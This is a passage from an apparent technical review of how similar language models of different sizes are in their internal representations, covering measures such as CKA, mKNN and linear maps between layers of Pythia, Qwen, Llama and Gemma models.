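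The 2.8B model has the smallest heads of any Pythia model with at least 1 billion parameters. An unusual head dimension alone does not make a model an outlier, because the 1B model has heads twice as large as those of the 1.4B and 6.9B models and still matches both. Small heads in particular might be the problem. If so, the 410M model, with a head dimension of 64, should also fail to match the 6.9B model, but Brown and colleagues did not publish that comparison.

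The mismatch could also be an accident of one training run. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, trained image networks of the same design from different random seeds. Each network had a clear block of similar layers, but the blocks did not resemble each other across networks. If language models behaved the same way, a single mismatched model would not be surprising, but the agreement among the other three Pythia models would be harder to explain. The copy of the suite trained on the full Pile includes a second 2.8B model. If it also failed to match the other sizes, an accident would be unlikely and the architecture would be a better explanation.

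Another possibility is that a few extreme vectors determine the CKA scores. Nguyen and colleagues found that the blocks in their image networks came from a small number of images that produced very large activations. In one network these images had blue backgrounds, and in another, trained from a different seed, they had white backgrounds. These images made one direction account for most of the variance, so that direction largely determined the CKA scores. When Nguyen and colleagues left out the 10 percent of images with the strongest effect, the blocks disappeared in all three training runs they examined.

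Massive activations, the extreme coordinates of language models, may play a similar role. They often occur at the first token of a sequence or at delimiters such as full stops. *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues, 2025) measured them in nine Pythia models from 14M to 12B. At the end of training, the largest activation was 83 times the median in the 14M model, 2,350 times in the 1.4B and 3,200 times in the 12B. As in Conjecture's earlier study, the extreme values were weakest at the two ends of the network, here the first one to three layers and the last one or two. These boundaries are close to those of the three groups that Brown and colleagues found in the 6.9B model, so massive activations may be what separates the groups.

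A few tokens with extremely long vectors could also make one model an outlier. Suppose two of the 1,024 tokens in a sequence have vectors 50 times as long as the rest, pointing in the same direction. Debiased CKA ignores each token's inner product with itself, but it keeps the inner product between these two tokens, which can outweigh all the other pairs combined. If a second model has extreme vectors at the same two tokens, the score will be close to 1 regardless of how similar the models are on the other 1,022. The score will be close to 0 if the second model's extreme vectors are at different tokens, or if it has none. The 2.8B model could therefore have a low score even if it represents ordinary tokens much as neighbouring models do.

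Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues also report that the pattern of massive activations across layers was noisier in the 2.8B model than in other large Pythia models. They trained a statistical model to predict the eventual size of massive activations from a network's architecture. The most useful predictor was the number of attention heads divided by the width, which is the inverse of the head dimension. Networks with smaller heads tended to have smaller massive activations. The two explanations may therefore be connected, since the 2.8B model's small heads could change its massive activations, which could in turn lower its CKA scores. The evidence is weak, because it comes from only nine models whose architectural properties mostly vary together, and Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues did not compare representations between models.

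Extreme vectors seem the most likely explanation, since they would account for the 2.8B model's unusual CKA scores despite its normal performance. This would be easy to check by recomputing the scores without the tokens with the longest vectors, or by using mKNN, which a few extreme tokens can hardly affect. Brown and colleagues report neither test. Until someone runs them, the low scores are not good evidence that the 2.8B model processes text differently from the rest of the family.

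### Comparing models on a single task

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose a method called Congruity for testing whether two models solve a task in the same way. This is a narrower question than whether the models represent all text alike. The method does not require knowing either model's algorithm. Sun and Toneva applied it to several sizes of GPT-2 and Pythia.

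The task was indirect-object identification. Given "After Anna and Tom sat down, Tom passed the salt to", the model should continue with "Anna". Earlier studies had traced the circuits, meaning the attention heads and other components, that solve this task. They found that Pythia models of all sizes use much the same algorithm, though larger ones use more components to carry it out. They also found that GPT-2 small and medium share a circuit, and that the two families differ. Sun and Toneva could therefore check their results against these findings.

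Their method works as follows:

1. Find the attention heads in each model that do not contribute to the task.
2. Make variants of each model by replacing the outputs of those heads with the outputs they produce when the two names in the sentence are swapped. The relevant heads are unchanged, so each variant should still use the original algorithm.
3. Measure how well a linear map can turn one set of representations into another, and use this to check whether a variant of model A is closer to another variant of A or to a variant of model B. Do the same starting from B.
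4. Repeat this with many variants. If each model's variants are always closer to each other, Congruity is 0. If they are closer only half the time, the two models cannot be told apart and Congruity is 1.

Sun and Toneva first tried the method on small transformers built to use known algorithms. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the six algorithms sorted the list first, and the other two looked for duplicates. Congruity was high between models with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 among the four sorting algorithms and 0.01 between the sorting and duplicate-finding algorithms. An intermediate value can therefore mean that two models use related but different algorithms.

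For indirect-object identification, Sun and Toneva made ten variants of each language model and used 200 sentences. Congruity averaged 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but only 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia. It was higher for two of the pairs between families, Pythia-160M with GPT-2 medium and Pythia-410M with GPT-2 small. Sun and Toneva are unsure why, but suggest that the attention heads that copy the correct name to the output may have subtly similar representations in these models.

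Sun and Toneva found that the 2.8B model was equivalent to the 160M model on this task, and they conclude that a researcher need only study the smaller model to understand how the larger one identifies indirect objects. This does not contradict Brown and colleagues' finding that the 2.8B model was an outlier, because the two studies used different inputs and measures. Sun and Toneva's short sentences about two people are much more uniform than text from the Pile. Their measure also uses a linear map, which can shrink or stretch individual directions, so one extreme direction affects it less than it affects CKA.

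The comparison between families is harder to interpret because GPT-2 and Pythia differ in training data and tokenizer as well as in their algorithms for this task, and any of these differences could lower Congruity. The high values within families are more useful because the circuit studies support them independently. But these values come from one simple task, and two models that solve it the same way may still differ on others.

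### Comparisons in other families

*Evolution of LLM Stages*, a student project by Gandikota, Loftus and colleagues, compared all layers of Llama models with about 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. They averaged the token vectors of each text and used RSA instead of CKA. Early layers were very similar, middle layers varied more, and later layers were similar again. They reported no numerical scores. The high similarity of early layers agrees with the Pythia results, but the variation in middle layers could come from the different measure and inputs as easily as from a difference between the families.

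No one appears to have published a comparison of all layers across the OPT sizes, so it is unknown whether OPT has the same three groups of layers. Such a comparison would also be a good test of the explanation based on attention heads, because OPT-2.7B has the same depth, width and head dimension as Pythia-2.8B but different training data. If OPT-2.7B also failed to match the middle layers of the other OPT sizes, the architecture would be the likely cause in both families.

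## Whether larger models resemble each other more than smaller ones do

The inputs that larger language models represent as similar tend to match those of other networks more closely than smaller models' do. There is less evidence that larger models also match more closely in how similar they represent those inputs to be. The studies compared language models with vision models or with language models from other families, so they are only indirect evidence on whether the large models in one family resemble each other more than the small ones do.

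### The capacity hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks are converging on a shared representation of the world, even when they learn from different data, with different objectives, or from images instead of text. One cause they propose, the capacity hypothesis, concerns model size.

One argument that larger models resemble each other more starts from a model's hypothesis space, the set of functions the model can compute as its parameters vary. Suppose one function is the best possible. Two small models may both be unable to compute it, so each learns the best function in its own space, and these two functions may differ. Larger spaces are more likely to contain the best function, so two large models can both learn it.

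To support a claim about internal representations, the argument needs four assumptions:

1. A single best function exists.
2. Larger models can compute it, or at least come closer to it.
3. Training finds the best function within a model's reach.
4. Models that compute nearly the same function also have similar internal representations.

It is safe to assume that models in one family share a single best function. Training penalises a language model for giving low probability to the token that comes next. The average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true frequencies in every context. All Pythia models have the same data and tokenizer, so they share this optimum. A vision model and a language model do not share an optimum, so Huh and colleagues must also assume that images and text reflect the same underlying reality.

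Larger models do generally come closer to the optimum, but this does not guarantee that they are closer to each other than smaller models are. Let f* be the best function and d a distance between functions. For any two models A and B,

|d(A, f*) − d(B, f*)| ≤ d(A, B) ≤ d(A, f*) + d(B, f*)

Suppose two small models are at distances 5 and 4 from the optimum, and two large ones are at distances 2 and 1. The large models can be at most 3 apart, while the small ones can be up to 9 apart. But the small models could be only 1 apart if they differ from the optimum in the same way. This is quite plausible for two small models in one family, which might both learn common phrases and miss the same rare ones.

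Training also has to use the extra capacity. Every Pythia model saw the same number of tokens, so the largest had far fewer tokens per parameter than the smallest. In PolyPythias, two of the ten 410M runs went wrong.

The link from similar functions to similar representations is the weakest part of the argument. Two language models can assign nearly the same probabilities to outputs and still have very different representations. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, cite theoretical work showing that the usual training objective determines a representation only up to an invertible linear map. Such a map can change the distances between inputs and even which inputs are nearest neighbours. Suppose one model places three inputs at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2), so that the first input's nearest neighbour is the second. If another model stretches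 the first coordinate tenfold, the second input moves to (10, 0) and the third becomes the nearest.

In a transformer, the normalisation steps limit this freedom. Murphy and Brostow prove that stretching the residual stream would change what the model computes, while rotating it would not. But this applies to each model separately, so two separately trained models can still have different distances.

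### What the hypothesis predicts within a family

Huh and colleagues give a second reason for convergence, the multitask scaling hypothesis, which is the idea that the more tasks a model has to perform, the fewer representations can serve all of them. This cannot explain a difference between sizes within a family, because every member is trained on the same data with the same objective. Only capacity varies, so a family is a good place to test the capacity hypothesis on its own.

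The prediction depends on which models are compared. The argument applies as described to two different sizes, such as 1.4B and 6.9B. Both should be closer to the optimum than the 70M and 160M models are, so they have less room to differ.

It predicts much less about two runs of the same size. Two 14M models with different random seeds have the same hypothesis space, so the best function they can reach is the same. If they still differ more than two 410M models do, the cause must be either how training proceeds or the fact that models can represent the same function differently. Nguyen and colleagues found that differences between runs of the same size can be large in image networks.

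### Similarity and capability

Huh and colleagues ran two comparisons that supported their hypothesis. In the first, they grouped 78 vision models with varied designs, objectives and training data by average performance on a benchmark of image tasks. They then measured mKNN within each group on a set of photographs of places. Models in the high-performing groups were more similar to each other than models in the weaker groups were.

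The other comparison used images from Wikipedia as input for vision models and their captions as input for language models. An image and its caption count as the same input, so mKNN can be computed as usual. The similarity between a language model's representations and those of the vision models increased roughly linearly with how well the language model predicted text. The language models most similar to one vision model, DINOv2, also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics.

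Width does not raise the chance level of mKNN, so this evidence avoids the main distortion in CKA. But both comparisons rank models by performance, which also depends on the quality and amount of training data. A model may perform better and resemble other good models because its developers used similar data, not because of its capacity.

Huh and colleagues also cite earlier work in which larger image networks trained on CIFAR-10, a small set of labelled pictures, were more alike than smaller ones. This is closer to a test within one family, but it was done before corrections for width were common.

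### Language models compared with vision models

Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison of language and vision models with calibrated scores. They tested 204 pairs of models, drawn from three families of language models (BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA) and five of vision models, on 1,024 captioned images. For each caption they averaged the language model's token vectors, and for each pair of models they took the highest score over all pairs of layers. The widest representations had eight times as many dimensions as there were inputs, and at that ratio chance alone produces very high CKA scores.

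Calibration reduced the correlation between linear CKA scores and the language models' capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, which rotates one representation to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining gap, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For mKNN, it stayed near 0.85.

Gröger and colleagues conclude that calibrated CKA shows no systematic increase with model size. The 204 pairs behind the correlation of 0.45 involve only a dozen language models, and a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance among 12 independent points. Most of the apparent rise in CKA probably came from width and depth, but we can't tell from these data whether a small real rise remains.

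Gröger and colleagues also tested a version of CKA that gives weight only to pairs of inputs that are very close together, and found no similarity after calibration. The models therefore matched in which inputs were neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours were. They propose that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods rather than a shared overall geometry. This is a weaker claim than Huh and colleagues' claim, since two representations with the same overall geometry would also have the same neighbourhoods.

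In comparisons between video models and language models given the captions, mKNN also rose with the size of the language model, but only when the video model was large. With smaller video models, mKNN stayed low whatever the size of the language model, so comparing against a weak model can hide a trend.

### Agreement about structure and agreement about distance

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that mKNN and CKA differ in two ways. mKNN covers only close neighbours and ignores distances, while CKA covers all inputs together and depends on distances. Comparing their results therefore cannot show whether models differ in the overall arrangement of inputs or in distances in general. Separating these possibilities requires a measure that covers all inputs but ignores distances.

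They used the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects every input to every other, directly or through other inputs. One way to build it for a single model is as follows:

1. List all pairs of inputs in order of distance, with the closest pair first.
2. Go down the list and link each pair, unless earlier links already connect the two inputs.
3. Stop when all inputs are connected. With n inputs, this takes n − 1 links.

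If T_X and T_Y are the sets of links for two models, the score is the share of links they have in common:

overlap(X, Y) = |T_X ∩ T_Y| / (n − 1)

For unrelated models, the expected overlap is 2/n, or about 0.002 with 1,024 inputs. Like the chance level of mKNN, it does not depend on width. You and colleagues calibrated the score as Gröger and colleagues did, using the same 1,024 inputs and again 204 pairs of models. All the pairs shared more links than expected by chance, and the overlap generally grew with the size of the language model. Agreement about which inputs are related therefore seems to extend beyond small neighbourhoods.

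However, much of the spanning tree reflects local structure. It always links each input to its nearest neighbour, and with 1,024 inputs these links make up at least 512 of the tree's 1,023. If the inputs form two widely separated groups, only one link crosses the gap. Two models could therefore place many such groups quite differently and still share most of their links. This makes the overlap's rank correlation of 0.97 with mKNN unsurprising, and the overlap is weak evidence that models converge on the same broad layout.

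You and colleagues then tested the role of distance directly. They kept the same links and neighbours but gave each shared one a weight:

w = exp(−|log D_X − log D_Y| / τ)

D_X and D_Y are the distances between the two inputs in each model, divided by a typical large distance in that model. The parameter τ sets how strict the comparison is. If the two distances differ by 10 percent, the weight is 0.91 for τ = 1, 0.39 for τ = 0.1 and almost zero for τ = 0.01.

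Stricter settings are bound to lower the scores, so it is more useful to check whether the scores still rise with model size. You and colleagues held the vision model fixed and calculated the rank correlation between size and score within each language-model family. The table gives the averages.

| Setting | Nearest neighbours | Spanning tree |
|---|---|---|
| Distances ignored | 0.913 | 0.770 |
| τ = 1 | 0.735 | 0.645 |
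| τ = 0.1 | 0.376 | 0.388 |
| τ = 0.01 | 0.269 | 0.353 |
| τ = 0.001 | 0.351 | 0.319 |
| τ = 0.0001 | 0.293 | 0.128 |

The correlation with size weakens for both measures. The decline from τ = 1 to τ = 0.0001 was statistically significant, although each family had only three to five models. The strictest settings are hard to interpret because almost no pair of distances matches that closely, so the scores are near zero and small chance differences can reorder them. The drop at τ = 0.1, by about half or more, is more convincing because the scores there kept more than a third of their original size and every pair of models still scored above chance. Using cosine similarity instead of distance barely changed the overall pattern.

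These within-family correlations show that a larger BLOOM model agrees more with a given vision model than a smaller one does, but they do not compare members of a family with each other. If language model A shares a fraction a of its neighbours with the vision model, and B shares a fraction b, then A and B must share at least a fraction a + b − 1 with each other. This minimum is above zero only if a and b average more than one half. Murphy and Brostow found that language models and image classifiers shared only about a quarter of their neighbours. At that level, two language models could both move closer to a vision model without becoming any more alike.

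### Pairs of language models from different families

Murphy and Brostow compared 23 language models from five families (Pythia, Qwen3, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3), ranging from 160 million to 32 billion parameters. They examined how each model's internal state affects its output, rather than recording how the models respond to texts.

For each word, they looked for the direction in the residual stream that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word, either at the current position or later. If u is the word's vector in the table that scores possible next tokens, this direction at a given layer is

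v = Jᵀu

J is the Jacobian averaged over many texts, a matrix that describes how a small change at that layer alters the stream at the last layer. Murphy and Brostow call the resulting set of word vectors the model's J-space. They calculated these vectors for 1,456 English words that are single tokens in all five families, and used debiased CKA to compare the similarities between words across models.

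There were 207 pairs of models from different families. At 87 percent of the models' depth, their average score was 0.78, against 0.002 when the words were shuffled. To measure the effect of size, Murphy and Brostow fitted the equation

A_ij = a + γ · ½(log₁₀ N_i + log₁₀ N_j)

where A_ij is the score of models i and j, N is the number of parameters, and the constant a takes a separate value for each pair of families. The separate constants matter because two families may be alike for reasons unrelated to size, such as similar training data. The slope γ is then the expected gain when both models become ten times larger.

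The slope was 0.052 for debiased CKA (95 percent confidence interval 0.022 to 0.087) and 0.068 for mKNN with ten neighbours (0.042 to 0.101). Two 10B models from different families would therefore score about 0.05 higher on CKA than two 1B models from the same two families. When only one model in a pair got larger, its mKNN scores rose by about half as much, and this held in all five families.

Most of the growth in CKA occurs below about 1 billion parameters, and after that the scores level off. Only Pythia and Qwen3 have members that small, so this part of the trend depends on a few models. The levelling off may explain why Gröger and colleagues found so little growth in calibrated CKA, since all the LLaMA and OpenLLaMA models have at least 3 billion parameters.

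Murphy and Brostow also compared ordinary activations, which are closer than J-space to what "representations" usually means. They averaged each model's vectors over short texts ending in a given word. Similarity in mKNN again rose with model size, but the confidence interval for the slope ran from 0.006 to 0.113, so the effect could be close to zero.

Even a real rise in these scores may not mean that larger models have more features in common. Wider models can score higher on debiased CKA simply because superposition causes less interference between their features. The same could be true of mKNN, since interference can change which inputs are nearest to each other.

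### Comparison with untrained networks

Shuffling the inputs shows how similar two unrelated representations would appear, but not how much of the similarity comes from training, because even untrained networks can represent the same inputs in similar ways. A network with random parameters is a stricter baseline.

Murphy and Brostow replaced the parameters of every layer with random values in ten of their models, keeping only the trained tables that convert between tokens and vectors and the final normalisation. The average CKA between families was still 0.57, compared with 0.78 for the fully trained models, so nearly three quarters of the score did not require trained layers. This is because each layer only adds to the residual stream, so the word vectors in the output table pass through random layers almost unchanged. Compared directly, those tables have a CKA of 0.64 across families.

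Some of the agreement comes from the trained layers themselves. Murphy and Brostow removed from each model's word similarities whatever its output table could predict, and the remaining similarities had a CKA of 0.40 in early layers and 0.54 in late ones. Controlling for how often words occur together in text lowered the late-layer score only from 0.78 to 0.72, so shared word statistics are not the main reason for the agreement.

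Untrained layers can score higher than trained ones. Murphy and Brostow took 14 vision models trained on unlabeled images, added a simple classifier to each, and compared their J-spaces with those of the language models. The mKNN score was 0.140, but it rose to 0.174 when they replaced the vision models' layers with random ones and retrained the classifier. The trained models' score also fell by 0.022 for each tenfold increase in their size.

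A study of scale therefore needs an untrained baseline at every size. The 0.57 for language models is an average over ten models, so it does not show whether the baseline rises with size. If larger models have more similar output tables, some of the slope of 0.052 could come from those tables rather than from the layers between input and output.

The problem is probably worse within a family, because all members split a text into the same tokens. Repeated tokens alone can push debiased CKA close to 1 in the first layers, as in the earlier example of unrelated embedding tables. A high score between two Pythia models is hard to interpret without the score for two untrained Pythia models of the same sizes.

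### Pairs within one family

Murphy and Brostow excluded the 46 same-family pairs from the 253 possible pairs of their 23 models because models in a family share training data, tokenizers and training methods. This makes sense for a study of whether independently developed models converge, since same-family pairs may score higher for reasons unrelated to size. Consistent with this, Sun and Toneva's Congruity scores were much higher within families than between them.

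For a question about one family, the shared data and tokenizer are an advantage, since they are the same for every pair. A similar regression could be used, with one constant for the family and an extra term for the difference in size:

A_ij = a + γ · ½(log₁₀ N_i + log₁₀ N_j) − δ · |log₁₀ N_i − log₁₀ N_j|

The extra term is needed because a 1B and a 10B model have the same average size on this scale as two models of about 3.2B, but are probably less alike. A positive γ would indicate convergence, while a positive δ would indicate only that models of similar size resemble each other.

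The layer-by-layer comparisons by Brown and colleagues cannot show whether larger models resemble each other more, because they include no numerical scores and no pair of small models to compare with the large pairs. One unusual model, such as the mismatched 2.8B model, can also strongly affect a trend across only eight sizes.

Size may also matter less than design. For example, Lee and colleagues found low correlations for the input tables of the larger Llama 3 models, which may be because those tables are separate rather than because the models are larger. A plot of similarity against size alone would make the family appear to diverge as it grows.

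The same-size pairs in PolyPythias avoid this problem. If the slope that Murphy and Brostow found between families also held here, debiased CKA would be about 0.08 higher between two 410M runs than between two 14M runs. The rise could be larger, since all these models are below 1 billion parameters, where they found most of the growth. The two failed 410M runs would need separate treatment, because including them could lower the average at that size and hide a real increase. Without them, 28 pairs of 410M runs would remain.

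A test of whether larger models in a family resemble each other more should use both mKNN and a corrected form of CKA, and subtract the score of untrained models at each size. If mKNN rose and CKA did not, the family would follow the pattern that Gröger and colleagues found between language and vision models. If both rose only as much as they do in untrained models, the increase would come from the architecture and the inputs, not from what the models had learned.

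## Which layers and which training stage of a large model a small model resembles

Murphy and Brostow compared models at 87 percent of their depth, assuming that layers at the same relative depth correspond. That assumption needs separate evidence, because a small model might instead match only the first layers of a large one, or match the large model at an earlier stage of training.

### Truncation, stretching and undertraining

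The similarities between layers form a table with a row for each layer of the small model and a column for each layer of the large one. Each cell holds the similarity between those two layers.

If the small model is a truncated version of the large one, its layers perform the same computation as the large model's first layers, so layer m of the small model matches layer m of the large one. The high similarity scores then form a diagonal line that stops before the last columns, because the large model's later layers have no counterpart in the small model.

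If the large model is a stretched version of the small one, both have the same processing stages, but the large model spreads each stage over more layers. Layer m of the small model, which has L_S layers, then matches layer m · L_L/L_S of the large model, which has L_L layers, and the high similarity scores lie along the diagonal of the layer-by-layer table.

The undertraining hypothesis is that the finished small model resembles the large model partway through training. Testing it requires a separate table of similarity scores for each checkpoint of the large model. If the hypothesis is right, the highest scores should appear at a checkpoint before the last one. Undertraining could occur alongside either layer pattern, truncation or stretching.

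Qwen 2.5 1.5B has 28 layers and Qwen 2.5 14B has 48. If layers correspond by relative depth, layer 7 of the smaller model should match layer 12 of the larger one, since both are at relative depth 0.25.

| Layer of the 1.5B model | Match in the 14B model under truncation | Match under stretching |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 | 12 |
| 14 | 14 | 24 |
| 21 | 21 | 36 |
| 28 | 28 | 48 |

Under truncation, layers 29 to 48 of the 14B model have no counterpart in the smaller model. The two predictions differ little near the input, so the agreement between early layers in Pythia is consistent with both. The predictions are identical for models of equal depth, such as Pythia's 410M and 1.4B models or the 1.5B and 7B sizes of Qwen 2.5, so comparing these pairs cannot show which prediction is correct.

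Strict truncation is unlikely to hold at the output end, because the last layer of the 1.5B model has to produce a prediction, while layer 28 of the 14B model has 20 more layers after it. In a more realistic version, the first layers would match one for one, the last few would match the large model's last few, and the middle of the large model would do new computation. The hypotheses are therefore easiest to tell apart in the middle of the table.

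### Linear maps from Qwen 2.5 1.5B to 14B

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) filled in such a table for these two models in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* They asked whether a deeper model uses its extra layers for new kinds of computation or does the same computation in smaller steps. If the computation is new, it should be hard to predict from the small model's activations, and the number of predictable layers in the large model should be only about the number of layers in the small one.

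For every pair of layers they trained one linear map, f, that takes the residual stream of the 1.5B model at layer m and predicts the residual stream of the 14B model at layer l for the same token. With 28 and 48 layers this makes 1,344 maps, and training them took 80 days of GPU time. The score for each pair is the relative error

‖h_l(14B) − f(h_m(1.5B))‖ / ‖h_l(14B)‖

where zero means a perfect prediction. The method needs two models with the same tokenizer, so that the rows line up. It also needs models that developers trained separately, because a small model trained to imitate a large one might inherit its layers.

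The errors were lowest between layers at the same relative depth. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the 14B model is more likely a stretched-out version of the smaller one than a model that does entirely new computations. They published the errors as a heat map without summary numbers, and they note that they tested only one pair of models.

The result is evidence against strict truncation, which predicts high errors for the 14B model's last 20 layers no matter which layer of the small model the map starts from. It is weaker evidence that the two models perform the same computations in between.

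### What else could produce a diagonal

Both models receive the same tokens, and at the input each token's vector is just its entry in the model's embedding table. The 1.5B model has a width of 1,536, so a linear map can translate its vectors for up to 1,536 tokens exactly into the other model's vectors, provided the 1.5B model's vectors are linearly independent. That many common tokens make up most ordinary text. The error in the first corner of the results table can therefore be low even if the two models compute nothing similar.

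The output end has a similar problem. Let U_S and U_L be the tables that turn the final vectors of the small and large models into scores for the next token. If the two models gave the same scores, then U_S h_S = U_L h_L, and so

h_L = U_L⁺ U_S h_S

where U_L⁺ is the pseudoinverse of U_L. The product U_L⁺U_S is a single linear map. Two models with similar predictions therefore have final layers that are close to linearly related, however they arrived at those predictions. The argument leaves out the final normalisation, and the predictions of a 1.5B and a 14B model are only roughly the same, but it shows why the last corner of the table should have low error too.

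Agreement at the two ends can even create the diagonal between them. Suppose each model's stream at relative depth r is (1 − r) times a vector for the input token plus r times a vector for the predicted token, and the two vectors are unrelated, equally long on average and spread over the same dimensions. The best linear map from layer 7 of the 1.5B model would then have a relative error of 0 at layer 12 of the 14B model, 0.15 at layer 7, 0.45 at layer 24 and 0.80 at layer 36. The whole table would have a perfect diagonal, although neither model computes anything in the middle. The diagonal would show only that both models move from input to output at the same relative pace.

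To measure how much of the real diagonal comes from the end layers, one could predict each layer of the 14B model from the 1.5B model's first and last layers together, then check how much adding a middle layer improves the prediction. Csordás and colleagues did not report such a test.

Some indirect evidence suggests that shared tokens matter most near the input. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) compares how similar different language models' representations are for four kinds of text: natural sentences, lists of words, lists of invented words, and grammatical sentences filled with invented words. Representations were most similar for natural sentences at every relative depth, but the advantage over the other texts was smaller in the first layer than in later ones. In the first layer, representations were nearly as similar for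 meaningless strings as for real sentences, as one would expect if the similarity came mainly from the tokens. The larger gap in later layers suggests that similarity there depends more on grammar and meaning.

Murphy and Brostow found that the similarity between families rose from 0.50 after the first layer to 0.78 by 60 percent of the network's depth. J-space captures effects on the output, so these high scores partly result from the models' shared task of predicting words.

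Neighbouring layers are also very similar to each other, which blurs the diagonal. In Llama 3.1 70B, Csordás and colleagues found that the residual streams of adjacent layers often had a cosine similarity close to 1. If layers 11, 12 and 13 of a large model are almost the same, a small model's layer 7 will match all three about equally well. The matches expected under truncation and stretching are only five layers apart at layer 7, compared with ten at layer 14 and twenty at layer 28. The test is therefore most powerful at the end of the network, but there the two models' representations also become more similar because their predictions are similar.

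Finally, the error is an average weighted toward large components. Suppose a map has a relative error of 0.40, and the 14B model then gains a new component that makes up 1 percent of its stream's squared length. If the map misses it completely, the error rises only to 0.41. Such a component could still carry information the output depends on, such as the intermediate result of a calculation. The map will also always miss something, because its outputs can vary along at most 1,536 directions and the 14B model's stream has 5,120.

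A low prediction error can also overstate how similar the two models are. The high cosine similarity between layers comes from vectors that all point in roughly the same direction. If the average vector made up 80 percent of the squared length, a map that always returned this average would have a relative error of only 0.45 without using the small model. Csordás and colleagues found some ranges of layers easier to predict than others, and differences in the size of the average vector are one possible reason. Comparing errors for the same layer of the 14B model is therefore safer than comparing them across its layers. Feeding the predicted activations into the rest of the 14B model, which researchers call stitching, would test whether they contain the information that the remaining layers need.

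### Other comparisons of layers between sizes

Shah and Khosla (2025), in *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport*, also found a diagonal, using a method that matches all layers at once. When each layer picks its best partner separately, several layers can pick the same one and leave others without a partner. To avoid this, Shah and Khosla give every layer of one model an equal amount of mass and require every layer of the other model to receive an equal amount. If C_lm is the cost of matching layers l and m, the method finds the shares P_lm that minimise

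Σ P_lm · C_lm

under those two conditions. The cost C_lm itself comes from a similar matching of individual coordinates.

The researchers applied the method to Llama 3.2 1B and 3B and to Qwen 2.5 0.5B and 3B, with each model's token vectors averaged over 2,552 short texts. Early layers matched early layers, and late layers matched late layers. A single layer of the shallower model often matched several consecutive layers of the deeper one, which the researchers interpret as the deeper model dividing one stage of processing into several steps.

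Much of this pattern follows from the conditions placed on the matching. Llama 3.2 1B has 16 layers and the 3B model has 28, so each layer of the smaller model has to supply 1.75 layers of the larger one. Every layer of the larger model must receive its share, so truncation is not a possible outcome. The only real finding is that the matches run in order. Given that order, equal shares place them at equal relative depth.

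Even the order of the layers makes little difference to the quality of the match. When Shah and Khosla used the matches to reconstruct one model's activations from the other's on held-out texts, the results correlated with the true activations at 0.558 for the Llama pair and 0.510 for the Qwen pair. Matching layers at random gave 0.510 and 0.494. The coordinate matching also ignores that a rotated residual stream is equivalent to the original. Correcting for this was computationally feasible for vision models, and it raised one pair's score from 0.353 to 0.778, so the language-model scores may be far too low.

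Shah and Khosla found no diagonal when they compared layers one pair at a time with RSA or with linear prediction. The linear prediction result is surprising because Csordás and colleagues also used that method and saw a clear diagonal. Shah and Khosla's averaging over each text may explain the difference. An average preserves little about which token is at a given position or which comes next, and this information is what makes the networks similar at their first and last layers. The difference could also come from the choice of model pairs, or from noise in picking one best layer from many similar ones.

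In Gemma 2, the best match falls between the layers expected under truncation and stretching. *Semantic Convergence* (2025) compares sparse autoencoder features from the 2B model, which has 26 layers, and the 9B model, which has 42. It uses SVCCA, which measures how strongly combinations of one model's dimensions correlate with combinations of the other's. The highest score, 0.73, was between layer 14 of the 2B model and layer 19 of the 9B model. Under truncation, the match would be at layer 14 of the 9B model, and under stretching at about layer 23. However, neighbouring pairs of middle layers scored nearly as high, at 0.64 to 0.71, so the exact position of the peak means little. Early layers scored only about 0.35, whereas shared tokens would make them score high in a comparison of raw activations. The pattern therefore depends heavily on whether one compares features or raw activations.

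Two studies of specific kinds of information give conflicting results. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) found that the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B represented emotions best at a similar relative depth, and that their RSA score of 0.919 was the highest of any pair of models in the study. But the 3B model has 28 layers and the 8B model has 32, so truncation would predict almost the same position for a middle layer. Meta also made the 3B model by pruning the 8B one and training the result partly on the predictions of larger models, which could explain much of the similarity.

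The other study contradicts simple stretching, and it includes the same two Qwen models that Csordás and colleagues compared. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) reports which layer's activations best let a simple classifier tell whether a prompt came from an evaluation. The best layer was 27 of 28 in Qwen 2.5 1.5B, 1 of 48 in the 14B model, and 2 of 64 in the 32B model. Stretching would have put it near layer 46 in the 14B model. The trend was not smooth, since the best layer of the 0.5B model was in the middle. Two sizes of Llama 3.2 showed no such shift.

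The best layer for a classifier is a fragile measure, though, because when accuracy is almost the same at every layer, a tiny difference can move the best layer from one end of the network to the other. Information available after one layer probably concerns surface features of the text, such as the format of a test question, and the smaller model may have it in its early layers too. Comparing accuracy at every layer would be much more informative than comparing only the best layers.

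### Effective depth

Another way to test stretching is to check whether a recognisable change partway through the network stays at the same relative depth in larger models. Csordás and colleagues found such a change near the middle of Llama 3.1 70B, where the cosine similarity between a layer's output and the residual stream it adds to went from negative to positive. This showed that layers in the first half tended to remove information from the stream, while those in the second half tended to strengthen what was already there.

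Two other changes appeared at about the same point in the network. When they skipped a layer in the second half for earlier tokens, the predictions for later tokens hardly changed, although the same layers still mattered for the token being processed. They also used the logit lens, which applies the model's final scoring table to the stream at an intermediate layer to see what the model would predict if it stopped there, and found that this early prediction began to approach the final one. They conclude that the second half of the network mostly refines the prediction for the current token.

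Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, measured this change in four sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 1.5B to 32B. They call its position the model's effective depth and define it in three ways:

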